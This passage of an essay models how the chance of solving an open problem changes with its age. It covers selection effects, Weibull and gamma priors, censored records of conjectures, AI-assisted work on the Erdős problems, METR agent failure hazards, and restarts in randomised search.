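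In the two-rate example, learning lowers the effective hazard by about 6% of its value each year around year 20, so the underlying rates would have to grow by about 6% a year to keep it level. Under a gamma prior, learning lowers the hazard h by a fraction h/α each year. If h is 5% and α is 1, the underlying rates would have to grow by 5% a year to offset the decline.

If growth is slower than that, a problem can become easier every year while a well-informed forecaster becomes more pessimistic about it. Ord makes the same point about durability. We may know that a thing becomes more likely to fail each year and still raise our estimate of how long it will last, because its survival suggests it was robust all along.

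### What makes a rate fall or rise

A solution rate really falls when researchers use up their promising approaches. Suppose they try one approach a year, starting with the best. The first has a 10% chance of working, and each later one is nine-tenths as likely to work as the one before. After 20 failures, the next approach has a 1.2% chance. The chance of a solution is then 7.6% within 10 years, 10.2% within 20, and only 11.5% however long they continue. The forecaster knows all these chances in advance, so none of the decline comes from learning.

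The solution rate also falls when researchers leave. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that US federal funding for mathematics research has dropped by roughly 72% and that doctoral admissions at top research universities are down 15% this autumn. Measuring elapsed effort in researcher-years instead of calendar years accounts for past departures, but forecasters must still estimate how many people will work on the problem in future.

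The solution rate rises when a field gains people, tools or partial results. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives examples of all three from the Erdős problems, the questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collected the problems on a website and in August 2025 added a comment section, which brought in amateurs and let strangers work together. Many of them then began using AI models. In 2026, mathematicians reused techniques from one solved Erdős problem to disprove a version of another of his conjectures.

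These causes can work against each other. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because AI has started to solve them. The rise in the solution rate thus led an expert to stop working on the problems.

### Progress in stages

The simplest model of accumulating progress has two steps, which researchers must complete in order. Each has a known rate of 5% a year. Work on the first step began 20 years ago, and the forecaster can't see whether anyone has completed it. For a rate λ per step, the chance that the problem is still unsolved is the chance that neither step is complete plus the chance that only the first is:

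S(t) = exp(−λt) + λt × exp(−λt) = (1 + λt) × exp(−λt).

If a problem is still unsolved at time t, the probability that its first step is complete is λt/(1 + λt), and the hazard is λ times that probability.

| Years already unsolved | Chance that step one is complete | Effective hazard per year | Chance in next 10 years | Chance in next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9.0% | 26.4% |
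| 10 | 33.3% | 1.7% | 19.1% | 38.7% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 2.5% | 24.2% | 44.8% |
| 40 | 66.7% | 3.3% | 29.2% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 4.2% | 34.3% | 57.1% |

As the problem ages, the forecasts rise toward the 39.3% and 63.2% for a single step at 5% a year. Learning still works against this rise, since each year without a solution suggests that the first step may not be complete. At year 20, unseen progress adds 0.125 percentage points a year to the hazard and learning removes 0.0625, so the hazard rises by 0.0625 points a year.

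A forecaster should give the 20-year-old problem 39.3% and 63.2% if the first step is known to be complete, and 9.0% and 26.4%, the same as if work had begun today, if it is known to be incomplete. The forecasts of 24.2% and 44.8% are the averages of the two cases.

If the rate is also unknown, the hazard can rise and then fall. Suppose both steps have a rate of 10% a year or both have a rate of 0.5%, with equal probability. The effective hazard climbs from zero to a peak of 2.2% a year around year 13, then drops to 2.0% by year 20 and 0.8% by year 40. It rises at first because the first step is increasingly likely to be complete, and falls later because the long failure becomes strong evidence for the slow rate. At year 20, the chances of a solution within the next 10 and 20 years are 15.2% and 23.4%, compared with 12.5% and 19.5% for a single step. They are higher because 20 years without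 a solution is weaker evidence for the slow rate when there are two steps to complete.

### The Weibull curve

A forecaster with a record of many problems may want to test for a rising or falling hazard without choosing a particular mechanism. The Weibull curve is the simplest way to do this. Its hazard is a power of time:

h(t) = k × t^b.

A hazard of k × t^b rises over time if b is positive, falls if b is negative, and is constant if b = 0, which gives the exponential model. The cumulative hazard is k × t^(b+1) / (b + 1), so plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of time gives a straight line with slope b + 1. Suppose researchers solved 20% of a list of problems within 10 years and 36% within 40 years. The cumulative hazard equals the negative natural logarithm of the fraction still unsolved, so it is 0.223 at year 10 and 0.446 at year 40. It doubled while time quadrupled, so the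 slope is ½ and b is −½. The hazard therefore fell in proportion to one over the square root of time, from 1.12% a year at year 10 to 0.56% a year at year 40.

Two points always fit some Weibull curve. With more points, a bend in the line would show that the hazard does not follow a power of time. For example, it might jump, or rise and then fall.

### A growing rate of unknown size

Ord asks what happens to the Lindy effect if the hazard follows k × t^b but nobody knows k. He treats every value of k from 0 to some maximum K as equally likely. Averaging the Weibull survival curves over that range gives

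S(t) = (1 − exp(−Ku)) / (Ku), where u = t^(b+1) / (b + 1).

This is the formula for an atom of unknown half-life with u in place of time. Once Ku is large, S(t) is close to 1/(Ku), so it falls as 1/t^(b+1). This is a Pareto-like curve with α = b + 1 and an effective hazard of (b + 1)/t, which falls with age even for a problem whose own rate grows as a high power of time.

The following forecasts are for the 20-year-old problem. When k is known, it is set so that the current hazard is 5% a year. When k is unknown, K is large.

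| b | Known k: chance in next 10 / 20 years | Unknown k: effective hazard at year 20 | Unknown k: chance in next 10 / 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | 36.2% / 56.3% | 2.5% | 18.4% / 29.3% |
| 0 | 39.3% / 63.2% | 5% | 33.3% / 50.0% |
| 1 | 46.5% / 77.7% | 10% | 55.6% / 75.0% |
| 2 | 54.7% / 90.3% | 15% | 70.4% / 87.5% |

Growth in effort raises the forecast because it makes past effort a smaller share of the total. With b = 1, the cumulative hazard is 200k over the first 20 years and another 250k over the next 10. A problem still unsolved at year 20 has a 250/450, or 55.6%, chance of being solved by year 30.

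Ord shows that if the rate grows exponentially or faster, the survival curve loses its heavy tail and the Lindy effect disappears. For a rate of k × exp(gt) with a wide range of possible k, the effective hazard is g / (1 − exp(−gt)), which falls towards the growth rate g as t increases. With growth of 5% a year, a problem that has been open for 20 years has a 50.6% chance of being solved in the next 10 years and a 73.1% chance in the next 20. For a problem that has been open for 100 years, the chances are 39.5% and 63.4%, almost the same as with a constant hazard of 5% a year. The problem's own rate keeps growing, but each further year of failure is evidence of a smaller k, and in the long run the two effects cancel.

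A forecaster therefore needs to know both whether effort grows and how. In a field that adds ten researchers a year, the rate eventually becomes roughly proportional to time, and old problems still look harder than young ones. If the field instead grows by 5% every year, a problem's age eventually stops affecting the forecast.

### A jump in the rate

New tools may raise the rate suddenly instead of gradually. Suppose every possible rate triples from today. The next 10 years will then contain as much hazard as 30 years at the old rates. The past 20 years of failure still count as 20 years, because they happened at the old rates. With α = 1, the chance of solving the 20-year-old problem in the next 10 years is therefore 30/(20 + 30), or 60%, compared with 33.3% without the jump. The chance of solving it in the next 20 years rises from 50% to 75%.

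The size of the effect depends on the starting beliefs. In the two-rate example, tripling both rates raises the forecasts from 12.5% and 19.5% to 24.5% and 35.5%. If new tools help with easy problems but not hard ones, and so triple only the fast rate, the forecasts rise only to 16.6% and 21.3%. After 20 years of failure the problem is probably hard, so these tools are unlikely to help much.

Failures after the jump also lower the effective hazard faster than earlier failures did. With α = 1, the effective hazard rises from 5% to 15% a year at the jump, then falls back to 5% after another 13 years without a solution.

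### AI-assisted mathematics since late 2025

Recent mathematics provides a real example of a jump in the solution rate. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* dates the turning point to the summer of 2025, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and researchers began trying the models on open questions.

According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom's website listed 565 Erdős problems as solved and 652 as open by August 2026. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools then helped move about 100 more to solved between October 2025 and February 2026, or roughly 25 a month.

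Most of the AI help behind this apparent fourfold jump consisted of finding old proofs. Erdős had resolved Problem 333 in a 1977 paper, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper settled Problem 1089. In a hazard model, these problems count as solved in 1977 and 1981, even though people corrected the record only decades later. The earlier 111 changes also include rediscoveries. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind examined 700 problems that the site listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine.

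New solutions became more common during 2026. In May, another DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. A Russian news report, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), says that two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

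In October, OpenAI claimed that its agents had solved at least 372 of the about 4,000 problems it gave them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solutions came with formal code and that the company did not release data about the failures. The claimed success rate is about 9%, or 3% counting only the solutions with formal code.

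The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof he had found with its model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib organisations jointly certifying both the theorem's statement and its proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran his own checks of all 175,187 files and found no errors.

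A year earlier, a Pareto curve with α = 1 would have given the 166-year-old problem a 0.6% chance of being solved within twelve months. Every possible rate would have had to rise 166-fold to make that chance 50%. The solution doesn't show that rates rose nearly that much, since people single out the Riemann hypothesis partly because someone solved it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that people announce successes but not failures, and they call the result "a numerator without a denominator". Calculating a hazard rate requires that denominator, because the rate is the number of solutions divided by the total time that all the problems spent open, including the unsolved ones.

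Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of problems before testing any models. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and five AI models attempted all of them with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Bloom estimates, according to Epoch AI, that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. At the time of the test, AI tools had raised the solution rates of easy problems much more than those of hard ones. The Riemann proof came later and used an internal version of Claude, so the gap may have narrowed, but one success isn't enough to measure by how much.

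### A problem's age and the calendar year

For a single problem, age and calendar year advance together, so we can't tell from its history which of them changed the rate. Comparing problems posed at different dates can separate the two. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison can include a 1983 question about an optimisation method, which mathematicians working with AI settled in late 2025; Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026; and the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, to which Alpöge announced a counterexample in July. These four problems were 42, 80, 87 and 167 years old. Reaching a particular age would not explain a change in all of them within 14 months, but new tools could.

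Age remains useful evidence after such a jump. With α = 1, a problem posed in 2006 has an effective hazard of 5% a year in 2026, and one posed in 1946 has a hazard of 1.25%. If all rates triple, the hazards become 15% and 3.75%, so the older problem is still a quarter as likely as the newer one to be solved in the coming year.

However, problems of the same age can have different hazards if solution rates have changed. A problem that turns 20 just as rates triple has an effective hazard of 15% a year. One posed after the jump and still open 20 years later has been open only at the tripled rates, which is as much evidence of difficulty as 60 years at the old rates. Its hazard is 3/60, or 5% a year, the same as for a 20-year-old problem before the jump. Under this very vague prior, better tools raise the forecast most for problems that were already open when the tools arrived.

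### Telling selection from a real decline

A falling hazard on a list of problems may mean that every problem becomes harder to solve as it ages, or only that the easy ones are solved first. The times to solution can't distinguish these explanations, even with an unlimited number of problems. In the Weibull example, where researchers solved 20% of a list within 10 years and 36% within 40, every problem might be identical, with a solution rate proportional to one over the square root of its age. But the survival curve would be exactly the same if each problem had its own constant rate, with half the rates below 0.55% a year and a tenth above 15.8%.

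Economists face the same difficulty with unemployment. People who have been out of work longer find jobs more slowly, either because unemployment itself harms their prospects or because the most employable people find work first. Economists usually use the proportional hazard model, in which the hazard is the product of a time pattern common to everyone, the effect of observed characteristics, and a hidden constant that differs from person to person. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that the time pattern can be separated from the hidden differences if the model includes observed characteristics that affect the hazard. Others had argued that the data did not allow this.

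Consider two groups of problems, one with twice as many researchers per problem as the other. Suppose the hazard for the smaller teams' problems falls as in the gamma example with α = 1 and β = 20. Either selection or a real decline shared by identical problems could produce that fall, but the two explanations imply different hazards for the larger teams' problems.

| Years since work began | Smaller teams, either explanation | Larger teams, selection | Larger teams, real decline |
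|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 60 | 1.25% | 1.4% | 2.5% |

The larger teams' advantage shrinks from a factor of 2 to 1.14 by year 60 under selection, because they solve their easy problems sooner. It stays at 2 if the decline is real and depends only on age.

The method needs strong assumptions. The hidden differences must be unrelated to the observed characteristic, an assumption that would fail if the best-staffed problems were also the easiest. The rates must also have a finite average, as Heckman and Taber (1994) explain in *Econometric Mixture Models and More General Models for Unobservables in Duration Analysis*. The mixture that reproduces the Weibull curve has an infinite average because a few of its rates are enormous. Doubling every rate multiplies the hazard by 1.41 at every age. A real decline with a team effect of 1.41 would look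 identical, so comparing teams cannot distinguish it from the mixture.

*The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* (Heckman and Singer, 1984) gives other conditions. Instead of assuming a finite average rate, a researcher can assume a known form for how the weights on very high rates tail off. For some families of hazard curve, including the Weibull, a researcher who does assume a finite average rate doesn't need observed characteristics. These conditions help only researchers who have independent reasons to believe them, since the durations alone can't confirm them.

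Even when the conditions hold, the answer may require far too much data. In the least favourable case that Heckman and Taber describe, precision improves only with the logarithm of the number of observations. Halving the error obtained from a list of 1,000 problems would then require a list of a million. Heckman and Taber also report simulations by Heckman and Singer in which one method estimated the distribution of hidden rates poorly but still predicted durations well.

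Heckman and Taber also discuss two kinds of data that make the task easier. One is repeated durations for the same person, like Proschan's airplane records, which don't exist for research problems. The other is a characteristic that changes at a known date. Almost the same problems are open just before and just after the change, so a sudden difference in their hazard reflects a real change in the rate. This works even if the average rate is infinite. The arrival of AI tools could be such a change if some fields got them earlier for reasons unrelated to how hard their problems were. This is doubtful because AI companies turned to the Erdős problems partly because models do comparatively well in the areas those problems cover.

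The proportional structure may itself be wrong. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) tested it on labour market data with two durations per individual and rejected it.

Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, find that ignoring hidden differences between problems makes the estimated hazard rise less, or fall more, than the true one. A record with a falling hazard is therefore compatible with solution rates that are falling, constant or even rising. But a record in which the hazard clearly rises with age is evidence of a real rise, because hidden differences would only make the rise look smaller.

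### Deciding whether to add effort

If we assume past conditions will continue, the cause of a declining hazard rate doesn't affect the forecast. Under both explanations of the Weibull example, a 20-year-old problem has a 6.8% chance of being solved in the next 10 years and a 12.3% chance in the next 20, because the two explanations share one survival curve. But a funder who might change those conditions needs to know the cause. The next table compares three problems that have the same ten-year forecast at the current level of effort.

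| Why the hazard is low at year 20 | Chance in next 10 years, effort unchanged | Chance in next 10 years, effort five times greater |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths of the researchers left; the rate is known and now 0.795% a year | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| The rate is constant but unknown (gamma prior, α = 1, β = 101) | 7.6% | 29.2% |
| Researchers have used up the best approaches | 7.6% | 11.4% |

In the first case, the money brings back the researchers who left and restores the old rate. In the second, it multiplies every possible rate by five, though the problem may still turn out to be hard. When the approaches are running out, extra researchers only get through the remaining approaches faster, and together those have an 11.5% chance of solving the problem. A funder would then do better to pay for the search for new approaches.

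## What records of solved problems show

A declining hazard, whatever its cause, should be visible in a long enough list of problems with the dates they were posed and solved. Existing lists are short and uneven, and in the best known of them the hazard appears constant. Tests of AI agents and experiments with computer search provide much more data of a similar form.

### Censoring and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

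Many problems on any such list are still open. A conjecture posed in 1950 and still open in 2020 has a solution time of more than 70 years, but nobody knows how much more. Statisticians call this a censored observation.

Leaving out open problems makes research look faster than it is. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) has a table of conjectures that mathematicians have settled since 1960, including the epsilon conjecture, which took 3 years, and the Poincaré conjecture, which took 98. A conjecture from 1970 can appear there only if it took no more than about 50 years, so the table understates the average wait for recent conjectures.

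The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses both solved and open problems. Suppose three problems took 5, 20 and 50 years to solve, and three others are still open at ages 10, 30 and 80. All six reached age 5 and five remained open after it, so the estimate of S(t) drops to 5/6, or 83.3%. The problem that is now 10 years old then leaves the calculation, because its later outcome is unknown. Four problems reached age 20 and three remained open, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4 and becomes 62.5%. Two reached age 50 and one remained open, which brings the estimate to 31.3%. Using only the solved problems would give 0% at age 50, and treating the open ones as permanently unsolved would give 50%.

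If the hazard is constant, the estimate for this list is 3 solutions in 195 total years open, or 1.5% a year. Counting only the solved problems gives 3 solutions in 75 years, or 4% a year.

Medical researchers use the same estimator for patients who are still alive when a study ends, and *Too much information* (2022) applies it to computer searches that the experimenters stopped early. The estimator assumes that cases that leave at a given age have the same prospects as those that stay.

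On a plot of ln S(t) against age, the slope is minus the hazard rate, because ln S(t) is minus the cumulative hazard. A constant hazard gives a straight line, and a declining hazard gives a curve that starts steeply and flattens. With a constant hazard, the share of problems still open takes equally long to halve each time. In the gamma example with α = 1 and β = 20, it halves in the first 20 years, again over the next 40, and again over the next 80.

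### Conjectures listed on Wikipedia

The best-known list comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 it collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and the dates when people posed and resolved them. It updated their status in 2020. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the Kaplan-Meier estimate. This curve has a constant hazard of 0.59% a year, so the 20-year-old problem would have a 5.8% chance of being solved in the next 10 years and an 11.2% chance in the next 20.

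AI Impacts fitted the curve in a spreadsheet and left out the last point, at 750 years, because the estimated share of conjectures still open was zero, which has no logarithm. A Kaplan-Meier estimate reaches zero whenever the longest wait on a list ended in a solution, so this point may depend on a single conjecture. The point doesn't suggest that the curve flattens, and Bergal thinks it agrees reasonably well with the fitted curve, which would leave 1.2% of conjectures open after 750 years.

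Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. The list would then leave out some old open problems, making the hazard at great ages look too high. Especially hard conjectures may also become better known, in which case the list would leave out some that were solved quickly, making the hazard at young ages look too low. Both biases would make a declining hazard look closer to constant. Bergal adds that very recent solutions are probably easier to remember, and that the oldest part of the record contains few conjectures.

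Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied a similar list earlier, in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, and were more doubtful about what it could show. They found usable dates for 144 of Wikipedia's conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open. Their best constant rate was 1% a year, which gives a half-life of 69 years. AI Impacts also drew on Wikipedia but got a much longer half-life, 117 years.

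Hisano and Sornette simulated lists of conjectures with several other distributions of waiting times and found no significant difference in fit. One was a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. With their parameters, its hazard is about 1.2% a year at age 20 and 0.6% at age 200, so they could not use their data to tell a constant hazard from one that halves over 180 years. They preferred the exponential because it was the simplest. The choice matters little for the 20-year-old problem. The lognormal curve gives it an 11.3% and 21.1% chance of being solved over the two horizons, and the constant rate gives 9.5% and 18.1%.

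In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton (2019) recalls that the magazine *New Scientist* used a small set of solved conjectures to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Readers objected that the set contained only solved problems.

Hisano and Sornette's own estimate was 41%. They say they combined the rate of 1% a year with growth in the number of mathematicians, but they do not show the calculation. A constant 1% a year gives exactly 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the computer scientist Stephen Cook posed the question, to 2024. If that is where the figure comes from, it is the chance as seen from 1971. By 2012 the question had been open for 41 years, and the same rate gives only 11.3% for the 12 years left to 2024.

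### Why the hazard may look constant

Conjectures differ enormously in difficulty, so selection should make the hazard for the whole list fall. The straight line is therefore surprising.

One explanation is that quickly solved problems never enter the record, because a conjecture that someone settles within five years may never get a name or an encyclopedia entry. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list is missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle.

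Those are the ages at which the hazard should fall fastest. With α = 1 and β = 20, it drops sixfold over the first century, from 5% to 0.83% a year, but only twofold between ages 80 and 180, from 1% to 0.5%. The following table shows the share of such problems still open, both in a complete record and in one that includes only those that stayed open for at least 40 years.

| Age in years | Complete record | Only problems open for 40 years or more | Constant hazard, 117-year half-life |
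|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.0% | 100% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 28.6% | 85.7% | 74.4% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 55.3% |
| 200 | 9.1% | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| 300 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| 400 | 4.8% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

The complete record looks nothing like a constant hazard. The incomplete record stays within about six percentage points of a constant hazard between ages 100 and 300, and chance alone would produce errors of about five points on a list of 100 problems. The main differences are in the first few decades, when the incomplete record shows no solutions, and after age 300, when few conjectures remain.

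If this is the explanation, the 117-year half-life is a poor guide to young problems. The complete record would give the 20-year-old problem a 20% chance of being solved in the next 10 years, compared with 5.8% from AI Impacts' fit. Statisticians can correct for late entry by counting each problem only from the age when it joined the list. A conjecture joins roughly when it becomes well known, which is hard to date.

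The other explanation is that the number of mathematicians has grown. With α = 1 and the fitted hazard of 0.59% a year, growth of only 0.59% a year in the underlying rates would offset the effect of selection. Hisano and Sornette use world population, which grew by about 1.8% a year, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If every problem's rate grew that fast, a gamma prior with α = 0.33 and β = 56 years would give an exactly constant hazard with a half-life of 117 years, even though the rates would be extremely unequal across problems.

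However, this requires more mathematicians per problem, and the number of conjectures grew by about 2% a year, slightly faster than population. Each conjecture may therefore have received no more attention than before. The cumulative number of solutions grew faster, at about 3.5% a year. Solution rates may have risen, or recent solutions may be easier to remember. If growth in effort had raised the rates, mathematicians should have solved later conjectures sooner after they were posed.

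The more likely explanation seems to be that the lists are missing quick solutions, since this requires only that encyclopedias favour problems with a history. The lists are also too small to rule out a moderate decline in the hazard rate. If half of Hisano and Sornette's 60 solutions came from younger conjectures and half from older ones, chance alone could make the two estimated hazards differ by a factor of about 1.7.

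### The Erdős problems and other recent lists

The Erdős problems could provide a better record. Most of them are on Bloom's list because Erdős posed them, not because they took a long time to solve, so the list should include many quick solutions. There seems to be no published survival analysis of these problems, and the available dates would make one difficult.

In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems tracks snapshots of a database of Erdős problems. The latest snapshot lists 576 of 1,221 problems as resolved. The snapshots show when a problem's status changed in the database, which may be decades after it was solved. A survival analysis would also need the year Erdős posed each problem. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) proposes using that date to measure how long a problem stayed open.

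The label "open" is unreliable too. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke say it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. On 31 October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems then listed had this label. The Google DeepMind team that examined 700 problems also relied on it, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open. If mathematicians solved a problem after 10 years and rediscovered the solution after 50, an analysis that used the later date would overstate the time to solution by 40 years. Such errors move solutions from young ages to old ones and so hide a declining hazard.

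A problem's age would be a poor measure of the effort spent on it even if all the dates were exact. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the listed problems had received hugely different amounts of work. A problem from an obscure paper may have gone 50 years without a serious attempt. The recent wave of AI-assisted solutions also changed conditions for problems of every age at the same time.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), another recent collection, has different gaps. It gathers 717 records of open problems from papers that used AI, but gives no posing date for 388 of them. A language model labeled the problems "open" or "resolved" based on the papers' own descriptions. Because the records come from these papers, they leave out problems that nobody tried and most failed attempts that led to no paper.

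### AI agents and the hazard of failing

Researchers have debated the same mathematics for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and the data there are much better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on tasks and has measured or estimated how long each one takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues, summarises an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

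In a survival analysis of these tests, "time" is how long the task takes a person and "survival" means success, so the hazard is the agent's chance of failing per minute of human work. If this hazard declines, the agent is more likely to complete a long task than if it stayed constant. For an open research problem, the hazard is the chance of solving it, so a decline means a longer wait.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard. This would follow if a task consisted of many steps, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, and the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be 32% of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, these lengths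 were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%.

Human performance declined more slowly. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour ones. Ord says a constant hazard rate would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but that is the figure for 6 hours. The figure for 12 hours is about 0.4%, so the difference is much larger than he states. He suggests that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the data might combine people of different ability.

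In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. His shape parameter κ is b + 1 in the notation used earlier, so a value below 1 means a declining hazard. κ was below 1 for every model he tested and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, while for people it was about 0.37. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but κ did not change noticeably with capability.

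In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result in February 2026 because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He put the typical value at about 0.6. The value of κ makes a large difference for tasks far from the 50% horizon, as the following calculations from the Weibull formula show.

| κ | Success on tasks a tenth as long as the horizon | Success on tasks four times as long | Task length for 99% success, if the 50% horizon is one hour |
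|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93.3% | 6.3% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84.0% | 20.3% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 74.4% | 31.4% | 0.04 seconds |

The last figure, a twenty-fifth of a second, can't be right, because skilled people are reliable for longer than that. Hamilton himself cautions that the data provide little evidence about very high success rates. METR's log-logistic curve fitted better for seven models, and the Weibull curve fitted better for seven others. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

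A bigger problem is that κ describes a whole collection of tasks. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the pooled hazard will fall even if it is constant within each task, as it did for Proschan's airplanes. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Differences in difficulty also explain why κ was below 1 for every model, since METR gave them largely the same tasks. The agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

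Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that tasks with constant or even rising hazards can produce a pooled Weibull curve with κ below 1. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading models.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, two runs at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the others, both runs will succeed half the time.

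Zhao uses this to test the hazard within each task. Two runs at a task accumulate twice as much hazard as one run. If the hazard is constant, two runs at a task should both succeed as often as one run succeeds at a task twice as long. If the hazard declines, the single run's task must be more than twice as long to match that success rate, and if the hazard rises, the task must be less than twice as long.

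METR's data gave no evidence of a decline. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the declining side. The five most capable models in METR's first data release had intervals entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches. The second release was less clear. Three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison had intervals entirely on the rising side, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the 50% horizon for four successful runs out of four is about 2.3 times shorter than for one run. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

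These results depend on strong assumptions. Zhao assumes that runs are independent once the difficulty of the task is fixed, and that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties per minute. Reading the result as a rising hazard also assumes that a long task is a short one that continues. If a four-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour task, the test will show a rising hazard even if the agent's work does not deteriorate. Testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths would separate deterioration from this difference in difficulty.

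METR chose its tasks in advance and recorded failures as well as successes. The hazard for the pooled tasks fell, as expected in a varied group. This somewhat supports the view that Wikipedia's conjectures look different because so many quick solutions are missing from the list.

### Randomised search and restarts

Computer search provides thousands of attempts at a single problem, and the hazard is again the chance of finding a solution. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues studied programs that choose values for unknowns one at a time and go back, or backtrack, when the choices conflict. The number of backtracks measures a program's effort. The programs made some choices at random, so every run was a different search.

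One problem was to complete a partly filled grid so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Half of the 10,000 runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had not finished after a million. The tails of these distributions resemble Pareto curves, so the chance of finishing on the next backtrack fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number already made. Across eight cases, Gomes and colleagues estimated Pareto exponents (α) from 0.10 to 0.67.

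Every run was at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the decline. Gomes and colleagues suggest that a few early choices largely determine how the rest of a run goes. A run can finish almost immediately if those choices are good, but bad ones can leave it searching through an enormous number of possibilities that contain no solution. The longer a run has lasted, the more likely it is that its early choices were bad.

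The remedy is to stop and start again with new random choices. On one grid problem, 70% of runs had found no solution after 300 backtracks. When the program restarted every four backtracks, the failure rate for the same total effort fell to about 0.01%. In the timetabling example, restarting every 1,000 backtracks would reduce the chance of failure after 10,000 backtracks to less than one in a million. When runs are independent and have a fixed length, each has the same chance of success, so the hazard is approximately constant over many restarts.

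How long a search takes depends on how often it restarts. On a planning problem, the average search took 1,861 backtracks when the program restarted every 16 backtracks. It took 147,816 when the program restarted every 4, because few runs had time to succeed, and 13,456 when it restarted every 250, because too much effort went into bad runs.

Restarts are less useful when the hazard doesn't fall much. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail for a different kind of program, which starts from a complete guess and improves it step by step. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) later found that well-timed restarts made one such program 1.39 times as fast on average. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) proves that restarts help whenever the hazard approaches zero as a search goes on. Restarting makes no difference if the hazard is constant and wastes progress if it rises.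 *Counting-Based Search* (2014) reports one family of problems on which restarts slowed every method tested.

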